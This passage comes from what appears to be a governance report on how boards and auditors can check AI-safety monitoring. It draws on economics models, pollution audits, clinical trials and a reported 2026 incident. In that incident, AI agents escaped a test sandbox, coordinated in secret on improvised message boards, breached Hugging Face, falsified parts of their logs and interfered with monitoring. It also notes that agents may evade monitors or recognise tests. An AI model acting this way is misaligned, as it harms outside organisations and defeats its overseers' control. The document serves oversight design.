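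Such a test still leaves a lot to the judgement of the manager who applies it, and that manager may want to keep a release on schedule. Companies can reduce this discretion with a short list of events that managers must always escalate. The list should be short because a committee that gets urgent messages every day will soon stop treating them as urgent.

### A supervisor who gains by staying quiet

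Information can also get lost because someone benefits from the loss. Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) models this problem with a principal, who owns an organisation, an agent, who does the work, and a supervisor, who observes the agent and reports to the principal. Here "agent" means a person or team working on someone else's behalf, not an AI agent.

The model works as follows:

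1. The agent finds out whether conditions are easy or hard. In easy conditions, it can produce the same output with less effort.
2. The supervisor sometimes observes the conditions and sometimes observes nothing.
3. The agent chooses how hard to work.
4. The principal sees the output and the supervisor's report, but neither the conditions nor the effort.

The supervisor can prove what it saw by showing its evidence, which is hard to fake, but it can easily hide that evidence and claim to have seen nothing.

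If conditions are easy and the principal doesn't know, the agent can relax and still collect the pay for hard conditions. This advantage is worth *R* to the agent. An honest report would remove it, so the agent is willing to give the supervisor up to *R* to keep quiet. In a version that Tirole later developed with Jean-Jacques Laffont, some of the value is lost in the exchange because secret favours are awkward to deliver. If the supervisor receives only a fraction *k* of what the agent gives up, the principal must offer a reward of at least *k* × *R* to be able to rely on an honest report.

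In an AI company, the principal could be the board committee, the agent a research team, and the supervisor the safety team that monitors its experiments. Suppose reporting a finding would delay the research team by two weeks, and avoiding that delay is worth 100 to the research team. In return for silence, it can offer the safety team goodwill, praise at promotion time and help with future projects. If these favors are worth 40% as much to the safety team as the research team gives up to provide them, the committee has to make honest reporting worth at least 40 to the safety team.

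It could do this with pay or recognition. It could also reduce *R* by giving projects some slack in their schedules, so that a pause disrupts them less. Or it could reduce *k* by giving research managers no influence over the safety team's careers, which is one reason to put risk monitoring under a separate executive.

The supervisor in Tirole's model willingly reports evidence that helps the agent, so such evidence reaches the principal reliably. But a report of "we found nothing" can mean either that there was nothing to find or that someone is hiding what they found.

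Tirole's model leaves out at least two things that matter in AI. Its supervisor understands exactly what it has seen, but a safety analyst may see a strange log and not know what it means, so a reward for reporting could produce many doubtful warnings. The model's principal also wants the truth, but a safety team usually reports to executives before it reports to directors, and those executives may care more about the release date than the board does.

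### The Hugging Face attack as a reporting failure

Much of what outsiders know about reporting inside OpenAI before the July 2026 attack comes from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran the test in isolated virtual computers without internet access, but the agents could download software packages from an OpenAI-hosted service that had a connection to the outside.

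Security tools looked for unusual network and account activity, and other systems raised an alert when a service failed. The monitors that read an agent's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour had mostly covered staff use of coding agents rather than research work like this. OpenAI could therefore detect odd traffic without knowing what the agents were trying to do.

There were at least three earlier signs:

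| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI has not said whom the team told |
| 27 June | A security tool detected agents probing the internal network | Responders traced this to an ExploitGym run and its message board; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
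| 5 July | After the package service crashed, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | The security team rebuilt the service and closed the known weakness; the tests resumed on 7 July |

By 8 July, the agents had regained internet access and built another message board. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, 46 days after the first confirmed use of the package service to reach the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warnings, but the failures differed from one warning to another.

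The June alert was raised but went no further than triage. The responders understood much of what was happening, including the message board, but they had an innocent explanation because an agent in a hacking test is supposed to probe things. For its most serious alerts, OpenAI now expects the teams on call to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, the June responders would have had to show that the run was safe to continue.

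The July finding got further. Responders treated it as a serious security incident and reported the weakness to the company that makes the package software. But OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders responsible for that response did not understand the message board or its significance. Other staff had connected the board to ExploitGym eight days earlier. The leaders repaired a faulty service without realising that the agents using it were working together against the rules.

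If each sign had an independent 50% chance of reaching someone who would have stopped the tests, all three would fail to reach such a person only about 12% of the time. OpenAI may have been unlucky, but a shared cause seems more likely, such as nobody having the job of putting the three signs together.

Months before the attack, two employees emailed senior executives to warn that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time, and the employees said that no new security measures followed. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newspaper that the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them.

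If this account is right, better detection and clearer summaries would not have been enough, because the warning reached people who had the authority to act but also had a schedule to keep. This is a fairly clear argument for a route to directors that bypasses management, although the emails were about monitoring in general and contained no prediction of this particular attack.

### Why Hugging Face spoke first

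Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. By then it had contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It could see the damage on its own servers, and it later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

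OpenAI had evidence that Hugging Face lacked, but wasn't looking at it. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later, a security tool flagged unusual account activity on OpenAI's own systems. Responders at first had no reason to connect this with Hugging Face. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI disclosed its role the next day.

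Accounts differ a little over who discovered what. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company realised it had lost control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. OpenAI's technical report says the alert of 19 July started its investigation. Both can be roughly true, since the alert revealed that agents were misbehaving and the exchange with Hugging Face revealed what they had done. Either way, Hugging Face found the attack before OpenAI, whose agents carried it out.

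### What the investigators covered

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep control of untrustworthy AI systems, to examine the agents' behaviour. The investigators, who used AI agents for much of the reading, reported in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in a summary that the agents had found a universal way to cheat on the test within four hours, so anyone relying on a weekly summary would have learned of it days later.

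Some agents also tried to falsify the record of their own actions. METR found false entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that ultimately reach its monitors. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims, so this difference remains unresolved. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents deployed inside the company had interfered with its monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A detection rate measured on agents that ignore the monitors may therefore overstate how often a company would catch agents that take the monitors into account.

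The investigators worked mainly on the agents' conduct between 7 and 13 July. They did not examine how findings moved through OpenAI. Their scope excluded the company's own investigation and the earlier incidents in training, which would include the sighting in May. Apart from what employees told the press, the public account of what OpenAI's staff knew and whom they told therefore comes almost entirely from the company.

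### When the safety committee was told

Neither OpenAI's disclosure nor its technical report gives the date the Safety and Security Committee first heard about the attack. In the 21 July disclosure, OpenAI (2026) described a review "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee", so the committee presumably knew by then or very soon after.

OpenAI has not said whether the committee knew about any of the earlier signs. The committee may have heard about the July compromise straight away, or it may have learned of all three signs during the later review. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether to question the committee's judgement or its sources of information.

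OpenAI is now drawing up triggers for escalation, including attempts to get round a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and getting past another organisation's security controls. None of these requires harm to have occurred, and the May sighting would have met at least one. The published outline covers which internal teams must take part and who can pause an activity or approve restarting it, but it doesn't include a trigger for telling the committee.

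### The Medicare portal

OpenAI took longer to discover another case. Its agents gained access to a Medicare portal in June 2026, but the company did not discover this until August and reported it to the government in September. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, California's complaint also gives June as the date when OpenAI models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites.

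The Medicare dates contain two delays with different causes. Between June and August, nobody at OpenAI knew there was anything to report. The second delay came after the discovery, when someone at OpenAI knew but the company had not yet told the government. Some of that delay may have been sensible, since a company needs to establish what its agents accessed before it can usefully tell anyone. We can't tell from the months alone how long this took, or whether the committee heard before the government did.

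Reporting deadlines usually cover only the delay between discovering an incident and reporting it. Under SB 53, California's 2025 law on advanced AI, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. The law defines such incidents narrowly and may not cover access to a portal. Because most deadlines of this kind start at discovery, a company with poor monitoring discovers less and has fewer deadlines to meet. To correct for this, a committee could ask when each incident began and when the company found it, and track the gap over time.

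### GPT-4 in India

Two boards missed the same event at OpenAI in 2022. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models before release, but Microsoft reportedly tested an early version of the then-unreleased GPT-4 with users in India without waiting for the board's approval.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told the journalist Kevin Roose in 2024 that the joint board learned about the test from reports that Microsoft's Bing search engine was behaving strangely towards users. Microsoft at first denied that the test had involved GPT-4. It later acknowledged that some results had come from an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

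OpenAI's directors learned of the test by accident. According to the journalist Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025), an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting and asked about the test, which executives had not mentioned during the meeting.

The joint board had a clear right to approve the test in advance, but it depended on the people running the test to ask for approval. A technical barrier would have been safer, such as blocking a partner's users from a new model until the board had recorded its approval. The directors learned more from a brief conversation with an employee outside the room than from six hours with management. They may have been lucky that the employee recognised a director and felt able to speak.

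### Ways around the summary

Companies can make such conversations less dependent on luck. Directors can meet monitoring staff without the staff's managers present, on a regular schedule so that nobody has to explain why they asked for a meeting. Companies can also name a director for staff to contact. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, staff could anonymously tell the Responsible Scaling Officer about possible breaches, and the company committed to providing a way to bring complaints about that officer to the board.

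US law has required something similar in finance since 2002. The audit committee of a listed company must have a procedure for employees to submit concerns about accounting confidentially and anonymously. In a 2020 paper, Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 US companies. They found that companies whose staff used these systems more tended to face fewer lawsuits and pay smaller settlements later. This doesn't prove that the reports were the cause, because staff at better-run companies may simply be more willing to speak up. But it suggests that a committee should worry more when it receives few reports than when it receives many.

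SB 53 requires large AI developers to have an anonymous internal channel. The main rules are:

- Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents can use it.
- They can report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law itself.
- The company must update the person who made the report every month on its investigation and response.
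- It must share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out any officer or director whom the report accuses.

The law also protects these employees from retaliation if they have reasonable cause for such a concern and report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company.

The quarterly rule is valuable because it puts staff concerns in front of directors even if management thinks they are unimportant, but it is slow. If an employee had reported the message board in late May and met every requirement of the process, the directors might not have read the report until after the attack.

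The subject matter is narrow too. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An analyst who sees agents leaving each other notes may have no good reason to expect harm on that scale. Reporting a violation is often easier. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, so an employee can point to monitoring that the company promised but didn't provide. This works only if the framework makes commitments specific enough to be violated.

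The channel is only open to employees in risk roles, which excludes many of the people who see problems first, including contractors and probably many researchers who notice something odd in their own experiments. Anonymity also protects people less than it seems to. If only three people can read a certain log, their manager can narrow the author of a report that quotes it to those three.

Staff who bypass the normal reporting chain can only pass on what somebody has noticed. Suppose that in the earlier calculation staff have a 30% chance of taking any detected finding straight to a director, whether or not it gets through the normal chain. The committee would then see about 62% of serious findings instead of 50%. Even if staff reported every detected finding, the committee would see no more than 90%, because the monitors would miss one in ten.

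## How a board or auditor can check the monitors directly

Staff can tell directors only about problems that somebody has noticed. To learn what the monitors miss, a board or auditor needs someone to examine the system, the raw records or the staff directly instead of reading a report about them. Four direct checks are practical for an AI company: reading a random sample of raw records, repeating some of the monitor's work, planting known problems for the monitor to find, and visiting unannounced to watch people work and ask them questions.

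Directors would rarely do any of this themselves; they would send internal auditors or an outside assessor. But directors should decide which parts of the monitoring to check and see the results before the monitors' managers summarise them.

### Sampling raw records

An automated monitor clears most of what it reads, and people rarely look at those records again. An auditor can find out what is in them as follows:

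1. List every agent session in the period from a source the monitoring team doesn't control, such as the company's records of computing jobs.
2. Compare this list with the monitor's own list and investigate any session the monitor never received.
3. Draw sessions from the full list with a random number generator, so that the people under review can't influence the choice.
4. Read the raw transcript and network log of each session without seeing the monitor's verdict.
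5. Count the problems and calculate what the count implies about the rest.

Comparing the monitors' records with a list of computing jobs can expose a serious failure before anyone reads a transcript. An auditor who sampled only the records of OpenAI's misbehaviour monitors would have found none of the runs that led to the Hugging Face attack, but a list of computing jobs would have included them.

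If a fraction *p* of all records contain a problem, one random record is clean with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* random records are all clean with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one problem is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Share of records with a problem | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
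| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 |

The sample size needed barely depends on how many records the company has, so 299 records are about as informative for ten million sessions as for a hundred thousand. If all 299 are clean, it's unlikely that more than about 1% of the company's records contain a problem. At a company with ten million sessions a quarter, there could still be 100,000 sessions with problems.

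The formula also works only if the reader recognises every problem. If the reader spots only half of them, the chance of finding one in 299 records falls from 95% to 78%, and the auditor needs 598 records to bring it back to 95%.

An auditor who samples only some training runs can miss bad records that are clustered in one run. If one of 100 equally sized runs is bad from start to finish, 1% of all records are bad. An auditor who reads 30 records from each of ten runs chosen at random has only a 10% chance of including the bad run. Reading three records from each of the 100 runs also takes 300 records and is certain to include it.

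A board or auditor should sample closed alerts separately because problems are probably more common there than in ordinary traffic. The June 2026 alert, which OpenAI's responders explained as normal behaviour for a hacking test, would have been in that group.

None of these checks work if the company no longer has the records. To illustrate what an audit might find, Gomez and colleagues describe a company that deleted the conversations around its incidents on its normal schedule, before investigators could use them. Before planning a sample, auditors should probably check how long the company keeps its logs.

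### Repeating the monitor's work

Auditors can also re-judge the monitor's past cases using the same evidence. They learn less about the whole stream this way, but more about whether the monitor's decisions are sound.

The direction of the disagreements is often more useful than their number. An auditor might re-rate the severity of 200 alerts and disagree with the analysts on only 12. If the differences were just noise, about six of the analysts' ratings would be too harsh and six too lenient. All 12 would be too lenient only about 1 time in 4,000, so that pattern would suggest that something, such as a manager who dislikes delays, is pushing the analysts towards lower ratings.

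AI companies have an advantage here because they can keep an exact transcript and run it through a different monitor months later. But a replay tests only the monitor's judgement, not whether the monitor was switched on at the time or whether anyone would have answered the alert.

The auditor's judge must also be different enough from the company's monitor. If both use the same AI model, they may make the same mistakes when reading a transcript, and their agreement would be weak evidence that the monitor is right.

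### Seeded tests

In a seeded test, someone places a known problem in the monitored stream to measure whether the monitor reports it. Because the tester knows how many problems there are, the test gives a detection rate. A test of the monitoring for a coding agent could run like this:

1. An auditor outside the monitoring team lists the kinds of misconduct that matter most, such as using a password the agent found in a log.
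2. The auditor stages 50 sessions containing such misconduct and varies the details, so that the monitor can't succeed by recognising a template.
3. The auditor mixes them into normal traffic at random times and tells only one or two people, who can prevent responders from shutting down real work.
4. For each session, the auditor records whether the monitor flagged it, what the analyst decided and how far up the report went.
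5. Afterwards, the auditor labels the sessions as tests so that they don't distort the company's statistics.

The auditor can use the fourth step to test people as well as software. If the company's rules require managers to tell the board committee about a certain kind of event, the auditor can stage one and see whether the committee hears about it. The committee's chair would need to know in advance, because the directors might otherwise halt a release over a staged event.

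If the monitor catches 45 of the 50 planted problems, its estimated detection rate is 90%. With only 50 tests, that estimate is uncertain, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96% (using Wilson's standard method for proportions). Catching 450 of 500 would narrow the interval to between about 87% and 92%.

A measured detection rate also gives a board a firmer basis for deciding how much a quiet quarter should reassure it. Let *q* be the chance of a serious event in the quarter, as the board sees it before hearing from the monitors, and let *d* be the chance that the monitors would report such an event. If there are no false alarms, the chance that an event happened even though the monitors reported nothing is:

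*q*(1 − *d*) / (*q*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *q*)

If the board starts with a 5% estimate that there is a problem to detect, a quarter without alerts lowers that estimate to about 0.5% when the monitor's detection rate is 90%, but only to 2.6% when it is 50%. Uncertainty in the seeded test also makes the board's estimate uncertain. Detection rates of 79% and 96% would lower it to about 1.1% and 0.2%, respectively.

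For a committee, *d* has to cover the whole reporting chain. Only about half of serious findings reached the committee in the earlier example of lost information, so that committee should use the 2.6% figure. Real monitors also raise false alarms all the time, so a "silent" quarter is one in which investigators dismissed every alert, and *d* has to allow for the chance that they dismissed a real one.

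### Rare failures and agents that adapt

These calculations work only if the records and tests resemble the failures that matter. A catastrophe may come from a single session. If that session is one in ten million, a random sample of 299 has about a 0.003% chance of including it, and no practical sample size would do much better.

To find rare failures, auditors should choose some sessions deliberately, such as those that scored just below the monitor's threshold or involved agents with unusually broad permissions. This will usually turn up more problems per hour of reading than a random sample, but auditors also need a random sample to estimate how often problems occur across all sessions.

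For rare events, the starting figure of 5% is also mostly a guess. If the real chance is 20%, then after a quarter with no alerts from a monitor that detects 90% of events, there is still a 2.4% chance that one occurred. That is almost as high as the chance that would remain with a starting figure of 5% and a monitor that misses half of all events.

Agents that adapt are a harder problem because they may recognise a staged session, or misbehave only in ways they expect the monitor to overlook. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of planted problems but only 20% of misconduct by an agent trying to evade it. A quarter without alerts should then lower the board's estimated probability of misconduct from 5% to only about 4%, but a board relying on the 90% figure would lower it to 0.5%. This is a realistic worry, since OpenAI has reported that agents deployed inside the company interfered with its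 monitoring.

Auditors can have a capable AI model design the planted misconduct, with instructions to get past the monitor. This would give a more realistic detection rate, but only for the methods of evasion that the attacking model tried. Auditors should also keep their tests out of training data, or later models may learn to recognize tests.

### Unannounced interviews and visits

In an unannounced visit, an auditor picks a shift and a running job at random and joins in person or by video. The auditor asks an analyst to open the last ten alerts they closed and explain each decision. The auditor also asks to see the monitor's output for the chosen job, to check that it exists.

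Such a visit can reveal causes that the logs don't contain. For example, analysts may close one category of alert in bulk at the end of the month, or nobody on the night shift may know who can pause a training run. According to Gomez and colleagues, only interviews, walkthroughs and incident records can show where a company's practice differs from its documented procedures.

Unannounced visits are a poor way to measure how common a problem is, because ten alerts from one shift are far too small a sample. Analysts may also protect themselves or their colleagues, especially if a manager is in the room. Surprise mainly keeps people from preparing, so an auditor who needs a week to arrange access loses most of the benefit.

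### Giving the monitor a reason to look

Direct checks can also make human monitors more careful. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) studies how to motivate a monitor when the work takes effort and nobody else can see what the monitor observes. An earlier version (Rahman, 2010) begins with Ann, a restaurant owner who hires Bob to check every night that the money in the till matches the bills.

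If Ann pays Bob a fixed wage, he has no reason to count the money in the till. If she pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch, or for reporting none, he can make that report without counting. In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights she pays him only if he doesn't. Bob can't tell which report she will pay for unless he counts.

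The formal model has an owner, a worker and a monitor. The owner usually asks the worker to work but occasionally, in secret, asks the worker to shirk. Suppose that checking costs the monitor one unit of effort and the owner arranges a violation 5% of the time. The owner pays the monitor 1/0.05 = 20 for correctly reporting a violation, and 1/0.95, or about 1.05, for correctly reporting that the worker worked. On average, the monitor can then expect:

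- 0.05 × 20 + 0.95 × 1.05 − 1 = 1 if it checks and tells the truth
- 0.05 × 20 = 1 if it always reports a violation without checking
- 0.95 × 1.05 = 1 if it always reports that all is well without checking

The monitor gains nothing by guessing instead of checking, and slightly higher payments would make checking its best choice. But the rarer the violations, the larger the reward for catching one must be. If the owner arranges them only 1% of the time, the reward rises to 100. The owner can get as close as it likes to having a worker who always works and a monitor who rarely has to check, but only if it can pay without limit.

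Rahman also argues that, under fairly mild conditions, checking a monitor doesn't require an endless chain of further monitors. If the monitor departs from its instructions in a way that nobody could detect from the pattern of its reports, those reports must still distinguish work from shirking as well as before, so the monitoring still works.

Collusion is a bigger weakness. If the worker tells the monitor about the secret request, both can collect their pay without doing the work. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, studied chains of self-interested monitors in which any two neighbours can strike a corrupt bargain, and concluded that monitoring is impossible unless rewards or punishments are unlimited. Real analysts usually have some professional pride as well as self-interest, but the result is still a good reason to keep the schedule of seeded tests secret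 from both the monitoring team and the research team whose agents it monitors.

An AI company would have to change Ann's payment rule, because under it Bob loses his wage for reporting a mismatch if a thief robs the till on a night when Ann took nothing. The same rule would punish the company's analysts for finding real escapes. The company should reward them for catching planted problems and never penalise an honest report that turns out to be something else.

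The planted violation can be harmless. Rahman suggests that the worker could, for example, change the colour of his socks. An AI company could have an agent use a fake password that opens nothing.

Automated monitors don't respond to pay, so the incentive has to apply to the people who build and tune them. Those people may then tune the monitors to catch the auditor's tests specifically, so the auditor has to keep changing the tests.

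Many organisations already use some form of seeded test. Rahman lists airport screeners who see images of bombs superimposed on real luggage, investigators who smuggled nuclear materials across the US border to test its guards, and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where clients mix images of known quality into the work. These examples show that seeded tests are practical, but not how much they improve performance.

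### Internal audit

A board needs someone to run these checks year after year. Internal audit, the third line in the three lines model, is the usual choice because it should have access to any information it needs. Gomez and colleagues compare three ways for an AI developer to staff it:

| Staffing | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| In-house: employees do the audits | They know the systems, can follow repairs over time and keep sensitive material inside the company | Outsiders may not trust a company's audit of itself, and few people know both AI and auditing |
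| Co-sourced: an internal audit chief brings in outside specialists | The company gets specialist skills and more credibility while limiting who sees its secrets | Coordination is harder, and it may be unclear who must follow up a finding |
| Outsourced: an outside firm does most or all of the work | It is quick to set up, with experienced auditors who look independent | The company must share more secrets, and the firm may know little about its systems or want to sell it other services |

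One proposal is to have a permanent chief audit executive inside the company who can call on outside specialists. This seems right for checking monitors, because whoever runs a seeded test must know the company's systems well enough to plant a convincing problem.

Co-sourcing does not always provide a direct check. In one cited example, METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR worked mainly from the company's answers to a detailed list of assumptions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence, which protected the company's secrets. For a direct check, outside specialists should, at a minimum, choose which records the internal auditors open.

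In-house auditors may come from the safety team, which has the expertise. If they do, the company needs a cooling-off period before those auditors audit any monitor they helped build.

The audit chief proposes a plan, and the board or one of its committees approves it. Each finding has a named owner and a deadline, and goes to both management and the board. The auditors later look for evidence that the owner has fixed the problem.

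Standard practice is to audit high-risk areas about once a year. Gomez and colleagues point out that major AI models were coming out roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit can be three releases out of date. They suggest audits every three or six months for the areas that change fastest, and rapid reviews lasting six to eight weeks after an unexpected event. Even a rapid review may be too slow for a problem that develops as quickly as the Hugging Face attack did.

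*Continuous auditing*, in which software tests the controls all the time, would be faster, and seeded tests suit it well. But it requires a lot of engineering, and somebody has to check the auditing software.

The board also has to choose what to audit. A governance audit, which examines who makes decisions and how, is the cheapest kind but can miss technical failures. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had documented risk registers and incident policies but had failed to patch known vulnerabilities. An audit of the surrounding systems is more useful to a board worried about its monitors, because it tests whether logs capture the right events, alerts lead to action and responders can contain a problem.

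Auditors who see only policies and procedures can judge whether a control is well designed, but not whether it works. If a company withholds its logs, the auditors should offer only "limited assurance", a lower level of confidence, and explain why. A company can often avoid this by letting auditors read sensitive material in a *clean room*, an environment with no outside network connection and no way to copy anything out.

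The case for internal audit rests on reasoning drawn largely from other industries. Nobody has tested whether internal audit improves AI monitoring, so the best evidence on checking monitors comes from other fields.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting factories must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the regulator. The written rules were strict. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, often at a price too low to cover the cost of the measurements.

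Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator to change this. They randomly chose 233 of 473 plants for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four features:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), compared with the 24,000 that plants in the old system reported paying on average.
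- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without notice and typically ten days later.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeats.

Near the end, the engineers also repeated readings at plants in the old system, which let the researchers measure how much auditors misreported under each system.

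| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that were just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' readings for airborne particles that were just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

"Just below" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so it is unlikely that the new system had simply attracted better auditors.

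Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by under three percentage points, which could be due to chance. A likely reason is that the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme cases. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in more than 70% of cases where readings were over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where they were just above it. Honest reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where the plant expected the regulator to act on them, and an AI company's managers may well respond similarly to a board.

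The experiment can't separate the effects of the four features, because every plant in the new system got all of them. There is weaker evidence on two of them. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, and auditors in the old system became more accurate soon after engineers checked one of their plants. Duflo and colleagues also warn that auditors and engineers might have begun to collude if the system had run longer.

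They connect their repeat readings to Rahman's model. Because pollution varies from day to day, an auditor can't guess what the engineers will find, so nobody needs to plant a violation to test the auditor.

Most outside assessors of AI models have a similar conflict of interest, because the companies that train the models choose and pay them. Repeating an assessor's work should be easier in AI because a transcript stays the same, while emissions change within ten days. Random assignment would be harder because only a few organisations can assess an advanced AI model, whereas the experiment could draw on more than 30 audit firms each year. An AI agent might also learn a particular monitor's weaknesses, but a factory can't disguise its smoke in response to an auditor's habits.

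A board could copy one of the researchers' methods at almost no cost. False readings stood out in that research because they clustered just under the legal limit. A committee could ask for a chart of the severity scores its analysts assign to alerts and look for a similar cluster just below the score that requires a report to the board. A cluster may have an innocent explanation, but the committee would know which alerts to have rated again.

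### Site visits in clinical trials

Despite the Gujarat results, studies of clinical trials give good reason to doubt that more checking is always better. Monitors in these trials traditionally visit each hospital often. The ADAMON study, reported in *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring* (Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017), tested whether so many visits were worthwhile.

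One study randomly assigned 213 hospitals and clinics in 11 academic trials, 104 to extensive monitoring and 109 to a lighter version. Monitors checked all the data for every patient under extensive monitoring, and adjusted their work to the risk under the lighter version. In trials of intermediate risk, for example, they still confirmed every patient's consent, but checked other key data for at least 20% of patients at sites without noticeable problems and at least 50% at sites with them. They also checked everything for one patient per site to catch systematic errors.

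Independent auditors who didn't know which sites had received which treatment then examined the files of 1,618 patients. They looked for major violations, such as faulty consent or unreported side effects, that the monitors had not corrected.

Extensive monitoring took 2.1 times as many visits and 2.7 times as many hours on site as lighter monitoring, but it made no clear difference to major violations. The odds that a patient's file contained one were 0.96 times as high under lighter monitoring, with a 95% interval from 0.67 to 1.39. The researchers had decided in advance to accept any ratio below about 1.8. They estimated that extensive monitoring could have reduced the frequency of violations by 8.2% at most.

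The auditors found at least one major violation for 996 of the 1,618 patients, or 62%, although the researchers had planned for a rate of 5% to 10%. Both kinds of monitoring had therefore left many violations uncorrected, and it took an independent check to establish how many. Brosteanu and colleagues attribute part of the high rate to trial plans with complicated or poorly justified requirements, which monitoring cannot fix.

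*TEMPER*, a British study of three large cancer trials, examined how to choose which sites to visit. Staff at a central office tracked warning signs, or *triggers*, in each hospital's data. *Implementing monitoring triggers and matching of triggered and control sites* (Diaz-Montana, Cragg and colleagues, 2019) describes how such triggers determine the extent, timing and frequency of visits. The researchers paired each hospital chosen because of its triggers with one that monitors would not normally have visited. *Update on the temper study* (Stenning, Joffe and colleagues, 2013) reports that they matched the pairs on the number of patients and how long the site had been open. Monitors then visited both hospitals in each pair.

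Stenning, Cragg and colleagues, in *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials*, reported results for 42 pairs of triggered and untriggered sites. Monitors found a new major or critical problem at 88% of the triggered sites and 81% of the others. The 7-point difference could easily be chance (95% interval −8 to 23). When the researchers excluded problems with renewing patients' consent, the figures were 86% and 60%, so the triggers may have helped identify sites with other problems. But a company that visited only the triggered sites would have missed serious problems at most of the others.

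More frequent visits to risky studies don't necessarily produce more findings. *Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting* covers 43 studies monitored under ADAMON's framework, at a cost of $166 per documented finding. High-risk studies received more visits but did not produce more findings, perhaps because their organisers had planned them more carefully. Visits also let monitors train staff and build rapport with them.

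The Gujarat and ADAMON results are compatible because the researchers changed different things. In Gujarat, auditors had a strong financial reason to misreport, and the new system removed much of it while adding an independent check. In ADAMON, the monitors had no obvious reason to lie, and the researchers mainly changed how much the monitors checked. A board that suspects its monitors of slanting their reports should therefore spend money on independent checks and on changing who pays and promotes the monitors. If it thinks the monitors are honest but miss things, paying them to do more of the same work may achieve very little.

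ADAMON supports lighter monitoring only for trials of low or intermediate risk. It excluded high-risk trials because lighter monitoring of them would have been almost as extensive as full monitoring. The most capable AI agents probably belong in the high-risk group. Hospital staff also aren't trying to defeat the monitor when they make mistakes, so a lighter regime that works for them could fail against an agent that looks for gaps. ADAMON would therefore be a poor reason to stop monitoring some of these agents' sessions altogether.

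TEMPER probably transfers better, because automated AI monitoring relies heavily on triggers. If people investigate only the sessions that software flags, they never learn how many problems the other sessions contain. An AI company can copy the study's design by pairing each flagged session with an unflagged one of similar length and permissions, and giving both to a reader who doesn't know which was flagged. If the reader finds serious problems almost equally often in the two groups, the flags do little to identify the sessions that have them.

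## How external auditors rely on work done by others

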